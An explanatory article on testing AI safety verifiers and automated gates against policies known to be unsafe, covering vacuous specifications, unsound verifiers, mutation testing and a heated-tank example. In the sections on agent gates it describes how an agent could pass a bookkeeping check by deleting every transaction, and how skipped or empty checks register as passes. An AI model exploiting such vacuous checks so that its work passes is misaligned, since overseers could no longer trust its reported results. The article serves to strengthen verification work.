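# Testing AI Safety Verifiers on Policies Known to Be Unsafe

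## What a verifier's approval claims, and how it can be empty

A safety verifier is a procedure that decides whether an automated system meets a written safety requirement. Chip designers have used such procedures, called model checking, for decades, and researchers have since built similar tools for neural networks. Some AI safety researchers want the most capable AI systems to get a verifier's approval before anyone deploys them, because a proof covers every case that the mathematics describes, while a test covers only the cases somebody tried. But if the mathematics leaves out the danger, or the verifier's code has a bug, a dangerous system can get an approval that looks the same as a deserved one.

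### The claim behind an approval

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach in its most general form. It argues for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change its environment. A safety specification states which outcomes, or which probabilities of outcomes, are acceptable. A verifier determines whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit. The verifier examines the system's policy, which is the rule, program or trained network that maps the system's observations to its actions.

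An approval is a claim of the form "policy π, run in world model m, satisfies specification ψ". The paper's appendix defines these terms formally. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the exact probabilities. A specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), sometimes only to within a range, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set.

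W, the world model, is included because people mostly care about outcomes. Without it, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and outputs, and harm usually happens further downstream. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes a similar distinction between step-wise methods, which examine one decision at a time, and multi-step methods, which follow the policy and its environment together. A policy can behave well at every step and still fail because errors add up over a long run.

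Because the verifier's claim includes the world model W, it is a claim about W rather than the world. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0 to level 10, and even at level 9, where a formal proof can put the probability of failure at zero, that result holds only relative to the world model. They require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to be conservative where feasible. A verifier cannot enforce these requirements because W is its only source of information about the world.

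A footnote in the same paper illustrates the size of the gap. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the specification covers n steps, a proof in the model supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the policy meets the specification in reality. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and about 37 per cent over 1,000. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build good enough world models for open-ended settings, but the arithmetic applies to a simple controller as much as to a general-purpose AI system.

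A heated tank is an example small enough to check by hand. W consists only of the tank's starting temperature, 80 degrees, and a rule that each step adds 3 degrees if the heater is on and subtracts 2 if it is off. The specification S is that the temperature always stays below 100. The candidate policy, the one submitted for approval, turns the heater on whenever the temperature is below 90.

Under the candidate, the temperature goes 80, 83, 86, 89, 92, then cycles through 90, 88, 91, 89 and 92. Only eight different temperatures occur and the highest is 92, so a verifier can prove the claim by listing them. A verifier can also argue that the heater never runs when the tank is above 89 degrees, so it can never heat the tank past 92.

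A policy that always heats reaches 98 degrees at step 6 and 101 at step 7, which breaks the specification. No single heating step adds more than 3 degrees, and heating at 80 degrees is fine. The violation appears only when someone runs the policy forward in W.

### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. *Verified* means it proved the claim. *Falsified* means it showed a violation, usually by producing a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run of events in which the policy breaks the specification. For "always heat", the counterexample is the seven-step climb to 101. *Unknown* means the verifier could do neither within its limits of time, memory or precision.

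A verifier is sound if everything it marks verified meets the specification in the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it determines whether each case meets the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound.

A useful verifier can also return unknown, but it does so when its analysis is too coarse to decide. Suppose a verifier for the tank ignores the candidate's 90-degree threshold and tracks only a range, lowering the bottom by 2 and raising the top by 3 at each step. After seven steps the range runs from 66 to 101. The candidate never comes near 101, but this verifier cannot rule it out, so the correct verdict is unknown. Marzari and colleagues describe the same problem in tools for neural networks, where the computed range of outputs can be too coarse to certify or refute a property. The usual remedy is to split the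 inputs into smaller regions and check each one, but in the worst case the number of checks grows exponentially.

A verifier's approval can be empty if the surrounding software treats an unknown result as a pass. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, studied the automated checks on software that a deployed AI agent writes. These checks are tests rather than proofs, but their verdicts are used in the same way when deciding whether to release software. When a build looked unsafe to probe, the checking system skipped it and recorded a pass. Over four runs, it skipped 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. A check that needed a running build could therefore catch at most about 84 per cent of the broken ones, however good its logic. The data come from one deployment and the four runs may overlap, so the percentage does not carry over to other systems.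 The mechanism probably does, because the most badly broken builds are often the hardest to run.

*Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release gate that passed whenever its completed checks found no violations. One part of the gate ran neither of its two checks, so it had no violations to count and passed, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

### Vacuous satisfaction

A specification that applies to no cases can't be violated, which is an old problem in logic. In model checking, a system is said to satisfy a specification vacuously when the specification holds for a reason unrelated to the behaviour it was meant to constrain.

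The classic example is the rule that one part of a machine must eventually acknowledge every request from another. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, write it as AG(req ⇒ AF ack). AG means "at every point of every possible run", and AF means "on every run from here, sooner or later". The formula inside AG is an implication, which is true whenever its first half is false. So any system that never sends a request satisfies the rule, even if its acknowledgement circuit is broken or missing. A model checker that approves such a system is correct, but its approval doesn't show that the system can acknowledge a request.

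A mechanical check for this is to replace AF ack with "false", which turns the formula into AG(req ⇒ false), meaning "no request ever occurs". If the system satisfies that too, the acknowledgement half had no effect on the verdict and the original approval was vacuous. More generally, a part of a formula is irrelevant in a given system if replacing it with anything else leaves the verdict unchanged. When the part occurs only once, one substitution, of "true" or "false", is enough to determine this, so the check takes about as long as running the model checker a second time.

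Beatty and Bryant had described the problem in 1994 as "antecedent failure". Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, first formalised vacuity in 1997, and Kupferman and Vardi generalised its detection in 2003. Gurfinkel and Chechik report that the IBM group found that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. This was one laboratory's experience in the 1990s, but its engineers wrote specifications professionally.

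Automating the writing of specifications has not removed the difficulty. Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025) write in *LASA* that current methods for generating hardware specifications with large language models often produce vacuous ones. They give no rate, and they were introducing a tool meant to fix the problem.

A rate does exist for a related kind of software. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, examined the gates in their own software for AI agents. An agent attempts a task, a gate inspects the resulting files, and the agent tries again until the gate passes or the budget runs out. They call a gate vacuous if it passes when the work is absent or empty. One gate, for a bookkeeping task, required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass on the first attempt by deleting every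 transaction.

Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it couldn't detect a made-up citation to a report missing from the list. The gate found no citations to check and passed the document. Made-up citations are more likely than real ones to name an unlisted report, so the gate was more likely to miss them.

To measure how common this was, Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged finished work that the gates had accepted. Code with no access to the gates made most of the damaged copies through mechanical edits, which covered 57 of the catalogue's 69 tasks. AI models that had seen a task's stated purpose but not its gate made 38 more. Each copy was labelled "defective" based on the edit alone, before any gate ran. The tests found 47 faulty gates or gate behaviours in software that had already shipped.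 The paper overstates the result by describing all 47 as vacuous, because by its own breakdown two rejected correct work and eleven reported a rejection as a failure of the gate to run.

After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged copies. This result was not taken as reassuring, because the same damage had guided the repairs. The gates were then frozen and tested on a new kind of damage, which kept a file's structure but removed its content, leaving headings with nothing beneath them or functions that did nothing. The frozen gates wrongly accepted 14 of 60 such copies (23.3 per cent, 95 per cent interval 14.4 to 35.4). Ten of the 14 passed vacuously, because the collection being checked had been emptied and contained no items that could fail.

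This figure deserves some caution. The paper is a preprint about its authors' own gates, and the authors also judged the disputed labels, dropping seven of 21 apparent false acceptances because the edit had not really made the work wrong. The figure is also not comparable with IBM's 20 per cent, which counted specifications rather than damaged files. Still, the jump from zero to 23 per cent on the same gates seems hard to explain away. Their clean record against familiar faults was very weak evidence of how they would handle the next kind.

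### Four ways an approval can be empty

A verifier's approval claims that policy P, run in model W, satisfies specification S. It can go wrong in four ways. The model may be unable to represent the harm, the specification may not rule out anything relevant, the verifier may be unsound, or someone may have checked the wrong policy. This list follows from the form of the claim, not from any one paper.

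Suppose the person who modelled the tank copied the range of a thermometer that reads no higher than 95 degrees, so the temperature in W stops at 95. Under "always heat", the temperature in W rises to 95 and stays there. A sound verifier will correctly prove that the temperature in W is always below 100, while the real tank keeps getting hotter. A model whose environment never sends a request has the same defect.

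The specification can fail while the model is accurate. If S reads "whenever the alarm is on, the temperature is below 100", and the tank has no alarm, every policy satisfies it. Real cases are harder to spot. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 formal clauses, each written to deny certain access requests, and found that 12 of them covered no request at all. One restricted "registered private receivers" in a system where all 16 private receivers were unregistered. The rule sounds sensible, but three independent attempts to formalise it each gave a clause that covered nothing. The clauses had also passed a soundness check, but that check looked only for wrongly denied requests, so a clause that denies nothing always passes. The paper's remedy is to require that each clause cover at least one request.

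A bug in the verifier itself can make it approve an unsafe policy. A tank verifier that searches six steps ahead and then returns "verified" will approve "always heat", because the temperature at step 6 is only 98. Mature tools have made errors with the same effect. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 neural network verification competition in which the verifier Marabou returned "verified" on every instance of one benchmark. The organisers later found those results unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. No competing tool had found a counterexample on that benchmark, so the other entries did not contradict Marabou's results.

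Zhou and colleagues found real bugs in Marabou and two other leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists Marabou and NeuralSAT as sound and complete. Both papers can be right, because the survey describes the verifiers' algorithms and the bugs were in the code that implements them.

A verifier can check the wrong policy even when its mathematics is correct. Suppose an engineer changes the tank's controller to "always heat", but the verifier reads last week's file, which still contains the 90-degree rule. The proof is valid, but for a policy that nobody will run. Bhardwaj and colleagues came close to this when one agent wrote its files to a private folder while the gate inspected another. The gate rejected the unchanged files four times, and the researchers nearly published the result as a weakness of the agent. They discovered the mix-up only because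 the unchanged files contained a known defect. If those files had been an earlier, correct version, the gate would have approved the agent's work without checking it.

With any of the four faults, the verifier marks "always heat" as verified, and the verdict alone does not show which fault is present or that there is one. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) argues that a finding of "nothing bad" means something only once somebody has shown that the detector can fire. Xu tested this for one of the deployed agent's 13 checks, a detector for blank screens, and it fired on none of the 90 builds that people had labelled blank.

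No single paper appears to name and describe a test of safety verifiers on policies known to be unsafe. The parts of such a test come from work on vacuity in model checking, from mutation testing (in which programmers plant small faults to see whether their tests detect them) and from the benchmarking of neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the most direct precedent, a benchmark in which every instance contains a violation, so any verdict of "verified" probably means the verifier has a bug.

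The rejection test runs the verifier on policies already known to be unsafe, such as "always heat", with the same world model and specification it uses for the candidate. Nobody should believe the verifier's approval of the candidate until it has rejected these policies.

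## Setting up the test: verdicts, safe policies and labels

In *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, Bugrara (2019), an engineer at the blockchain company ConsenSys, ran an early version of the rejection test on a multi-signature wallet. This is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that makes a payment only when enough of its owners, in this case three, have signed it. The specification had seven rules, for example that the transaction must fail if the second signature is invalid. The prover proved all seven, taking between 2 and 49 minutes for each.

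The prover's output was only a yes, and Bugrara had two reasons to doubt it. Provers often have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so they contain bugs, and the specification was long and could easily contain a mistake too. Bugrara therefore made 32 faulty versions of the wallet, each with a small bug added, and ran the prover on each with the same seven rules. A faulty version counted as caught if the prover failed to prove at least one rule.

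One faulty wallet made the payment call twice. The prover still proved the five rules about who may authorise a payment, but failed on the two rules about the call itself. This pattern is decent evidence that the double payment caused the failure. Another faulty wallet put a zero in place of a fixed code in the data that the owners sign. Six of the seven proofs then hit a three-hour time limit. Bugrara counted this as a catch too, arguing that each rule had taken less than an hour to prove on the correct wallet, so a proof unfinished after three hours would probably never finish.

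That is reasonable for a spot check, but the test needs stricter rules, especially about timeouts, if people will use it to decide whether to believe later approvals.

### The order of work

The test has five steps:

1. Freeze the world model, the specification and the verifier, including its settings, its time limits and the software it depends on.
2. Collect known-unsafe and known-safe policies, and record the evidence for each label.
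3. Write the pass rule.
4. Run the verifier on every policy in the collection.
5. If the verifier passes, submit the candidate to the same frozen setup.

Small changes in the setup can change a verdict, so everything has to be frozen before the test. Bugrara's prover failed on a short program whose specification was correct, because the compiler had added a loop that was not in the source code. A newer compiler removed the loop, and the proof succeeded. The program's logic and the specification were the same both times, so a test with the old compiler would have been little evidence of how the prover performs with the new one.

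Testers set the pass rule before seeing the results because people who have already seen an approval they wanted have a motive to explain away a failed test. Bhardwaj and colleagues were careful, but they settled their disputed labels only after seeing the results. A rule written beforehand would have been easier to trust.

No published standard for the pass rule seems to exist. A workable one has four parts:

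- A single verdict of "verified" on a known-unsafe policy fails the test.
- A known-unsafe policy counts as rejected only if the verifier returns "falsified" with a counterexample that replays and shows the intended harm.
- A verdict of "unknown" on a known-unsafe policy leaves the test unfinished.
- The verifier must approve the known-safe policies, or a share of them that the testers fixed in advance.

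The verifier should also receive the test policies the same way it receives the candidate. For instance, if the software always loads last week's controller, the test can reveal this only when its policies go through the same loading step.

### Why "unknown" is not a rejection

Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy should hold it back if the verdict is either "unknown" or "falsified". The test should keep the two verdicts separate, because there an "unknown" can hide a false approval.

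Suppose the tank's specification is the empty one from earlier, about an alarm that the tank doesn't have, so every policy satisfies it. The verifier needs ten minutes to prove this for a complicated harmful policy, but the time limit is five. It returns "unknown", the testers record a rejection, and the verifier passes the test. With enough time, it would have approved the harmful policy and failed. The candidate policy is simpler, so the verifier finishes the proof in two minutes and approves it.

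A bug in the program is only one of seven possible causes that Bugrara lists for a failed proof. The others are bugs in the specification, the prover, the underlying solver or the formal description of the programming language, an incorrect lemma supplied by the user, and a prover that is not powerful enough. In one of Bugrara's trials, a proof that had taken under three minutes ran past a 30-minute limit after the program was given a parameter it never used. The change could not have made the program unsafe, yet it slowed the proof at least tenfold. This weakens the argument that a proof running three times longer than usual will never finish.

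Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, faced the same problem when scoring formal specifications. The method changes a test case's known correct output to a wrong one and uses the prover to check whether the specification still accepts it. One specification, which human reviewers had labelled strong, described a program that finds the numbers common to two lists. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right answer is 4 and 5. The specification rejected the wrong answer "6" but accepted "4" alone and "5" alone, because it required every number in the answer to be in both lists but didn't require the answer to include all such numbers.

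If the prover shows that the specification accepts a wrong output, that proof is solid evidence that the specification is weak. Rejection is less certain, because here it means only that the prover failed, and Lahiri cautions that people normally interpret such a failure as "unknown". The workaround is to prove first that the specification accepts all the correct outputs. The proof for a wrong output differs from one of these proofs only in a concrete value, so if the prover succeeds with the correct output and fails with the wrong one, the wrong value is probably the reason.

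Lahiri presents this as a conjecture. It seems plausible for pairs that differ in one number, but less plausible for whole policies, where even an unused parameter can make a proof fail. In the rejection test, a failed proof alongside a successful one is supporting evidence, but it should not count as a rejection.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) makes small faulty changes to programs and checks whether the specifications detect them. It also doesn't count timeouts as detections, and it excludes them from the score as inconclusive. Doing the same in the rejection test could inflate the score. If 90 of 100 harmful policies timed out and the verifier rejected the other ten, it would score ten out of ten. It is better to keep the 90 in the total and report them separately.

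### What counts as a rejection

A verifier that rejects a policy should give a counterexample, and someone should replay it. For "always heat", this means running the policy from 80 degrees and checking that the temperature reaches 101 at step 7.

Replay matters because some verifiers return "unsafe" when they have only failed to prove safety. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for decision-tree policies. It tracks boxes that contain every state the policy could reach, and returns "unsafe" if any box extends beyond the safe region. But the boxes can also contain states that the policy never reaches, so König and colleagues treat a "safe" verdict as a proof and warn that an "unsafe" one may be inaccurate. With only these two verdicts, the coarse tank verifier described earlier would call the 90-degree thermostat unsafe. An "unsafe" verdict should count as "unknown"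 if nobody can find a real run that causes the harm.

The counterexample must also show the harm for which the policy was included in the suite, because a harmful policy can fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a file that does not load. Amaral and colleagues put altered programs that are invalid before verification starts in a separate category and don't count them as catches. If "always heat" fails because its output is in the wrong format, the testers haven't learned whether the verifier can detect overheating.

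Some provers can't produce counterexamples, but testers can use them to try to prove the harm instead. Marzari and colleagues describe this for verifiers that compute a range containing all of a network's possible outputs. If the whole range lies inside the unsafe region, every real output must be unsafe, even though the verifier hasn't identified a specific one. For the tank, the prover could try to prove that "always heat" reaches at least 100 degrees by step 7. This works well when the testers know what the harm is, as they should if they chose the policy because it is harmful.

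Another option is to turn the specification into an executable check and run it on wrong outputs, as *SpecRL* (2026) describes. One of its examples is a weak specification for finding the largest number in a list. The specification applies only to lists with more than one element, and it requires only that the answer not be negative. The check therefore accepts any answer for a list with one element. This is a quick way to find a weak specification, but it can't reveal a bug in the prover because the prover never runs.

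Testers can also search for wrong outputs that the specification accepts. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a search that tries random outputs and then small changes to the correct one. The search assumes each input has a single correct output, which keeps it manageable. This assumption suits a sorting program better than a policy, which usually has several acceptable actions in any situation.

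Some specifications allow a small chance of harm, such as a 1 per cent chance that the tank reaches 100 degrees on a given day, so a single harmful run doesn't show that a policy violates them. If a verifier can't compute the probability exactly and returns a range, the testers should compare the whole range with the limit. The verdict is "verified" if the upper end is at or below 1 per cent, and "falsified" if the lower end is above 1 per cent. If the range includes values on both sides of the limit, such as 0.5 to 3 per cent, the verdict is "unknown".

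In the test, a verifier counts as rejecting a policy only if its lower bound on the probability of harm exceeds the permitted level. An upper bound above that level is enough reason to hold back a candidate, but it is too weak for the test, because a useless verifier that always returned "between 0 and 100 per cent" would reject every harmful policy. If the world model leaves some probabilities open and the specification must hold for all of them, the lower bound must be on the probability of harm in the worst case the model allows. If the verifier estimates the range from samples, the lower bound holds only with a stated level of confidence.

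### Counterexamples near a boundary

Computer rounding can change a policy's label when a result is close to a limit. Suppose a specification requires a tank to warm by less than 1 degree, and a policy warms it by 0.1 degrees ten times. The exact total is 1, so the policy breaks the rule, but adding 0.1 ten times in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0.9999999999999999, which satisfies it.

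The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, changed their rules this year because of this problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints to within a small tolerance. A tolerance on the inputs allows some that the original problem excluded, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a "counterexample" that was valid only in the loosened problem.

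Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software versions and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can count against a tool that claimed a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise other tools.

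Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not settle the true answer, because their own run of the network also involves rounding. But it does provide a reproducible answer and a separate category for cases too close to call, and both can be used in the rejection test. A known-unsafe policy should break the specification by clearly more than any rounding error. Borderline policies are still worth running, since mishandled rounding is a real fault in a verifier, but they belong in a separate group that does not decide whether the verifier passes.

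Counterexamples are worth checking. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or missing a counterexample. The totals for these tools ranged from one to 955, and the developer of the tool with 955 describes it as an early implementation. The totals combine both kinds of failure, so they do not show how many were false approvals.

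### Policies the verifier should approve

A verifier that rejects every policy passes the unsafe half of the test. Replay catches a verifier that invents counterexamples, because they fail when someone runs them. It doesn't help when the specification is too strict. If someone typed 85 degrees into the tank's specification instead of 100, "always heat" would exceed the limit at step 2, when the tank reaches 86, and the counterexample would be genuine. But the safe 90-degree thermostat also reaches 86 at step 2, so the verifier would reject it too.

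Known-safe policies expose this, and some of them should be close to the limit. In the tank, a thermostat that heats whenever the temperature is below 97 degrees keeps it from going above 99. A thermostat that heats below 98 degrees lets the temperature reach 100 at step 10, which breaks the specification. A verifier that approves the 97-degree thermostat and rejects the 98-degree one must be doing more than rejecting high temperatures. The coarse range-tracking verifier can't approve even the 97-degree thermostat, which is useful to know before spending time on the candidate.

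VNN-COMP's SAT ReLU benchmark includes both kinds of case. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from 100 logical formulas. Fifty can be made true by some choice of true or false for each variable, and the other 50 cannot. He encoded each formula as a small neural network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be made true, so the correct verdict is known before any verifier runs.

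The competition does not yet seem to use such known answers for scoring, although Ladner and colleagues list this as a future idea. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If every tool misses the violation, a false approval may go unpenalised, so a rejection test should use the known label directly.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) builds a much larger suite for software, using 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem has a formal specification, against which the verifier must accept the repaired code and reject a version with the reported bug. The suite also includes other candidate programs for each problem, some of them correct but written in a different way. If the verifier rejects one of these correct alternatives, the specification is probably tied to one way of solving the problem. A policy suite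 would miss this fault if every safe policy in it were a slight variation on the candidate.

Across two sets of problems and three verification systems, the suite contains 23,482 candidate programs, about two thirds of which the verifier must reject. Every candidate gets the required verdict, but Ma and colleagues revised each specification until it passed their checks and excluded any that accepted the buggy version. AI models also wrote many of the candidates and their labels. The perfect score applies to the finished suite and is little evidence of how often a first attempt at a specification would have passed.

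### Where the label "unsafe" comes from

A label has to come from a source other than the verifier under test. The three main sources differ in which of the four faults they can expose.

**Replay in the model.** The testers run the policy in the world model W and watch it break the specification S. This takes little compute and can reveal an unsound verifier, such as one that stops searching the tank at step 6. It can also reveal a verifier that reads the wrong file, provided the replay uses the right one. It can't reveal a fault in W or S, because the label depends on both. If W caps the temperature at 95 degrees, "always heat" never gets past 95 in the replay, and the testers would label it safe. The replay should use different code from the verifier's, since a shared bug would produce the same wrong answer in both.

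In **construction**, the testers plant a harm in the policy on purpose, so they know it is there. SAT ReLU does this with logic. Unlike replay, construction doesn't require anyone to find the violation by searching, so it can expose verifier bugs that appear only in difficult cases. SoundnessBench uses construction to hide counterexamples from ordinary search methods.

Construction can also expose a weak specification, but only if the label is based on what the specification was supposed to prevent rather than on its formal text. Bhardwaj and colleagues' damaged copies met this condition because their labels did not depend on the gates. A planted change may turn out to be harmless, so the testers need some argument that it causes the harm. Like replay, construction can catch a verifier that reads the wrong file.

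**Evidence from outside the model**, such as accidents, bug reports and runs in a more detailed simulator, can expose all four faults. It is the main way to discover that W cannot represent a harm, because the label does not depend on W. For example, a better simulation of the tank, in which the water can get hotter than the thermometer can read, would show that "always heat" is dangerous even though the temperature in W stops at 95.

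Ma and colleagues' bug reports are evidence of this kind. When they extended their method to a second set of software problems, they found 22 that none of their three verification systems could handle. The old and new code computed the same values, and the specifications described only values, so no specification could accept one and reject the other. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code, but two affected things like processes and files, which the verifier does not model. The verifier could not detect a harmful policy that did its damage there.

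Outside evidence has to be translated into the model before the verifier can use it, and the translation can introduce errors. Two of the verification systems at first accepted one of the 22 problems that had such an error. The verifier rejected the "buggy" version in the model because it produced wrong values, but those values came from the translation, and the real code had never produced them. Ma and colleagues withdrew the problem after review.

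Labels for the safe half can also be wrong. Lahiri found at least three problems where the supposedly correct output was a copying mistake, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. The prover had correctly rejected these outputs. Step 2 of the procedure therefore calls for the evidence behind each label.

### A first suite

A first suite can be small and crude. The testers list the hazards people worry about and the clauses of the specification, then write one obviously harmful policy for each item. They need both lists because the specification may have left out a hazard.

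For the tank, suppose the operator worries about overheating and also about the water getting too cold, say below 60 degrees. "Never heat" covers the second hazard. It takes the tank to 58 degrees at step 11. But S says only that the temperature stays below 100, so a sound verifier will approve this policy. The false approval shows that S lacks a clause. Once the engineers have added "and never falls below 60", they have a new specification, and the test starts again with these policies:

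| Policy | Reason for including it | What happens in W | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heat | Overheating | Reaches 101 degrees at step 7 | Falsified |
| Never heat | Water too cold | Falls to 58 degrees at step 11 | Falsified |
| Heat below 98 degrees | Overheating, close to the limit | Reaches 100 degrees at step 10 | Falsified |
| Heat below 97 degrees | Safe, close to the limit | Never exceeds 99 degrees | Verified |
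| Heat below 85 degrees | Safe, with a wide margin | Never exceeds 87 degrees | Verified |

Sometimes the testers will find that they can't write the harmful policy. For example, no policy can break the clause about the missing alarm, so the failed attempt shows that the clause is empty. Or the operator may worry that the heater will run while the tank is empty, but W has no variable for the water level. The model then can't represent the hazard, and the testers learn this before they run the verifier.

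## Making unsafe policies by mutation

The tank's first suite contained five handwritten policies. That works for a tank, but a larger controller may need hundreds, and people tend to write the failures they have already thought of. Mutation generates test policies automatically. A tool makes many copies of the candidate policy, each with one small change, and these altered copies are called mutants. Because a mutant is nearly identical to the candidate, the verifier usually does much the same calculation for both. A bug that would affect the candidate's approval therefore has a fair chance of showing up on a mutant too.

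### How mutation testing works

Programmers developed mutation to find out how good their tests were. If a program passes all its tests, either it is correct or the tests are too weak to reveal its faults. In 1978 DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward provided the basis for distinguishing these cases by breaking the program on purpose and rerunning the tests.

A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change, such as replacing "<" with "≤", deleting a statement or adding 1 to a constant. A mutation testing tool applies each operator everywhere it fits, one place at a time, so each mutant differs from the original by a single change. It then runs the tests on every mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one fails, and the mutant survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Later research, which *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*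 (2026) summarises, found this score a useful proxy for how well tests detect real faults.

A surviving mutant may mean that the tests are missing something. It may also be an equivalent mutant, which no test can kill because it behaves exactly like the original. For example, every temperature in the tank is a whole number, so "heat at or below 89" is an equivalent mutant of "heat below 90". No general procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people usually have to examine the survivors themselves.

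In the rejection test, the verifier, its world model and its specification together take the place of the tests. Bugrara's 32 faulty wallets were mutants in this sense.

### Two assumptions, and how far they carry over

Mutants are useful only if small artificial faults can stand in for real ones. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) describes the two assumptions behind this. The competent programmer hypothesis is that most programmers write code that is correct or nearly correct, so real faults are small and mutants resemble them. The coupling effect is the claim that tests that detect small faults will also detect most larger ones.

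The paper describes the coupling effect as well supported by several rigorous studies, and the evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis as inconclusive. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) notes that mutants are simpler than real-world faults. If so, the value of catching mutants depends mostly on the coupling effect, because it matters only if tests that catch mutants also tend to catch more complex faults.

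The competent programmer hypothesis seems reasonable for a policy that a person wrote. An engineer who means to type 90 may type 98, or may forget a check. The hypothesis is less convincing for a trained neural network, because nobody writes the network's weights. The engineer's mistake may still be small, such as a wrong constant in the training program, but it can change every weight in the trained network, so a mutation operator that imitates it has to change the training program. The hypothesis fails for a policy that somebody built to cause harm, since its author wasn't trying to write a safe one.

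The coupling effect is harder to judge, because the studies measured test suites for ordinary programs. The effect doesn't need to hold for a sound verifier, which never approves a policy that breaks the specification in the model. An unsound verifier has a bug, and whether a policy triggers that bug may have little to do with the size of the policy's own fault. For example, a verifier that mishandles one type of network layer could reject a thousand mutants of a network without that layer, then approve a harmful network that has it.

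When a verifier rejects mutants, that is decent evidence that it will reject unsafe policies that resemble them, but much weaker evidence that it will reject other unsafe policies. In a roughly similar case, Bhardwaj and colleagues' gates accepted none of the familiar kinds of damaged file, but accepted 23 per cent of a new kind.

### Operators for code, decision trees and neural networks

The tank's candidate policy can be written in code as a single instruction that turns the heater on if the temperature is below 90 degrees and off otherwise. Flipping the comparison gives a policy that heats only above 90 degrees. The two crudest policies in the first suite are also one change away from the candidate. Deleting the condition but keeping the heating action gives "always heat", and deleting the heating action gives "never heat".

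Amaral and colleagues assembled 40 mutation operators for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against specifications written alongside it. They adapted 30 from mutation tools for other languages. To find the rest, they read 1,475 code changes whose descriptions suggested a bug fix and looked for the mistakes that programmers had corrected. These included deleting a condition while keeping its action, using the wrong variable, swapping two arguments and putting two lines in the wrong order. All of these mistakes are also plausible in a controller. For example, a tank policy with the wrong variable might read the temperature of the room instead of the water.

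A decision tree is a set of nested if-statements, so it needs few mutation operators of its own. Testers can shift a threshold, swap the actions at two leaves, change the variable used in a condition, or remove a branch. The tank's policy is a tree with one condition and two leaves. In a larger tree, changing a rarely reached leaf produces a policy that misbehaves only in unusual situations, which is a harder test for the verifier than one that misbehaves everywhere. If the system can never reach the leaf, the mutant is equivalent to the original policy.

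For a neural network, testers can make the mutation before or after training. Two early tools, *DeepMutation* and *MuNN*, altered a network's weights, activations or training data. An agent-level operator by Lu and colleagues removed a neuron from a trained policy's input or output layer. A mutant that crashes is no use in a rejection test, and *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) points out that removing a neuron in this way will most likely crash the program, because the neighbouring parts of the network no longer fit.

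A small change to a policy's weights often has no visible effect, while a large one can damage the policy so badly that it is easy to reject. Testers can look for a policy between these extremes by gradually increasing the change and keeping the first network that violates the specification when they run it.

Tambon and colleagues mostly made their changes before or during training. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from numerical rewards for good results. Their 11 operators include adding noise to the reward, pairing an action with the wrong next state, and failing to record that an attempt has ended. These faults resemble real mistakes more closely than random changes to weights do. Their effects are also less predictable. Because training involves chance, the same fault can produce a nearly normal policy on one run and a useless one on the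 next.

This is less of a problem for a rejection test than it was for Tambon and colleagues, who wanted to know each operator's average effect. A rejection test needs only individual policies, so the testers can train ten networks with the same fault, freeze them, and label each one separately.

### Most mutants of a safe policy may be safe

A mutated policy may still be safe. This doesn't matter in ordinary mutation testing, because a good test suite should detect any change in the program's intended behavior. But a safety verifier should approve a changed policy if it is still safe, so testers need to label each mutant as safe or unsafe before they can count the verifier's approval of it as a failure.

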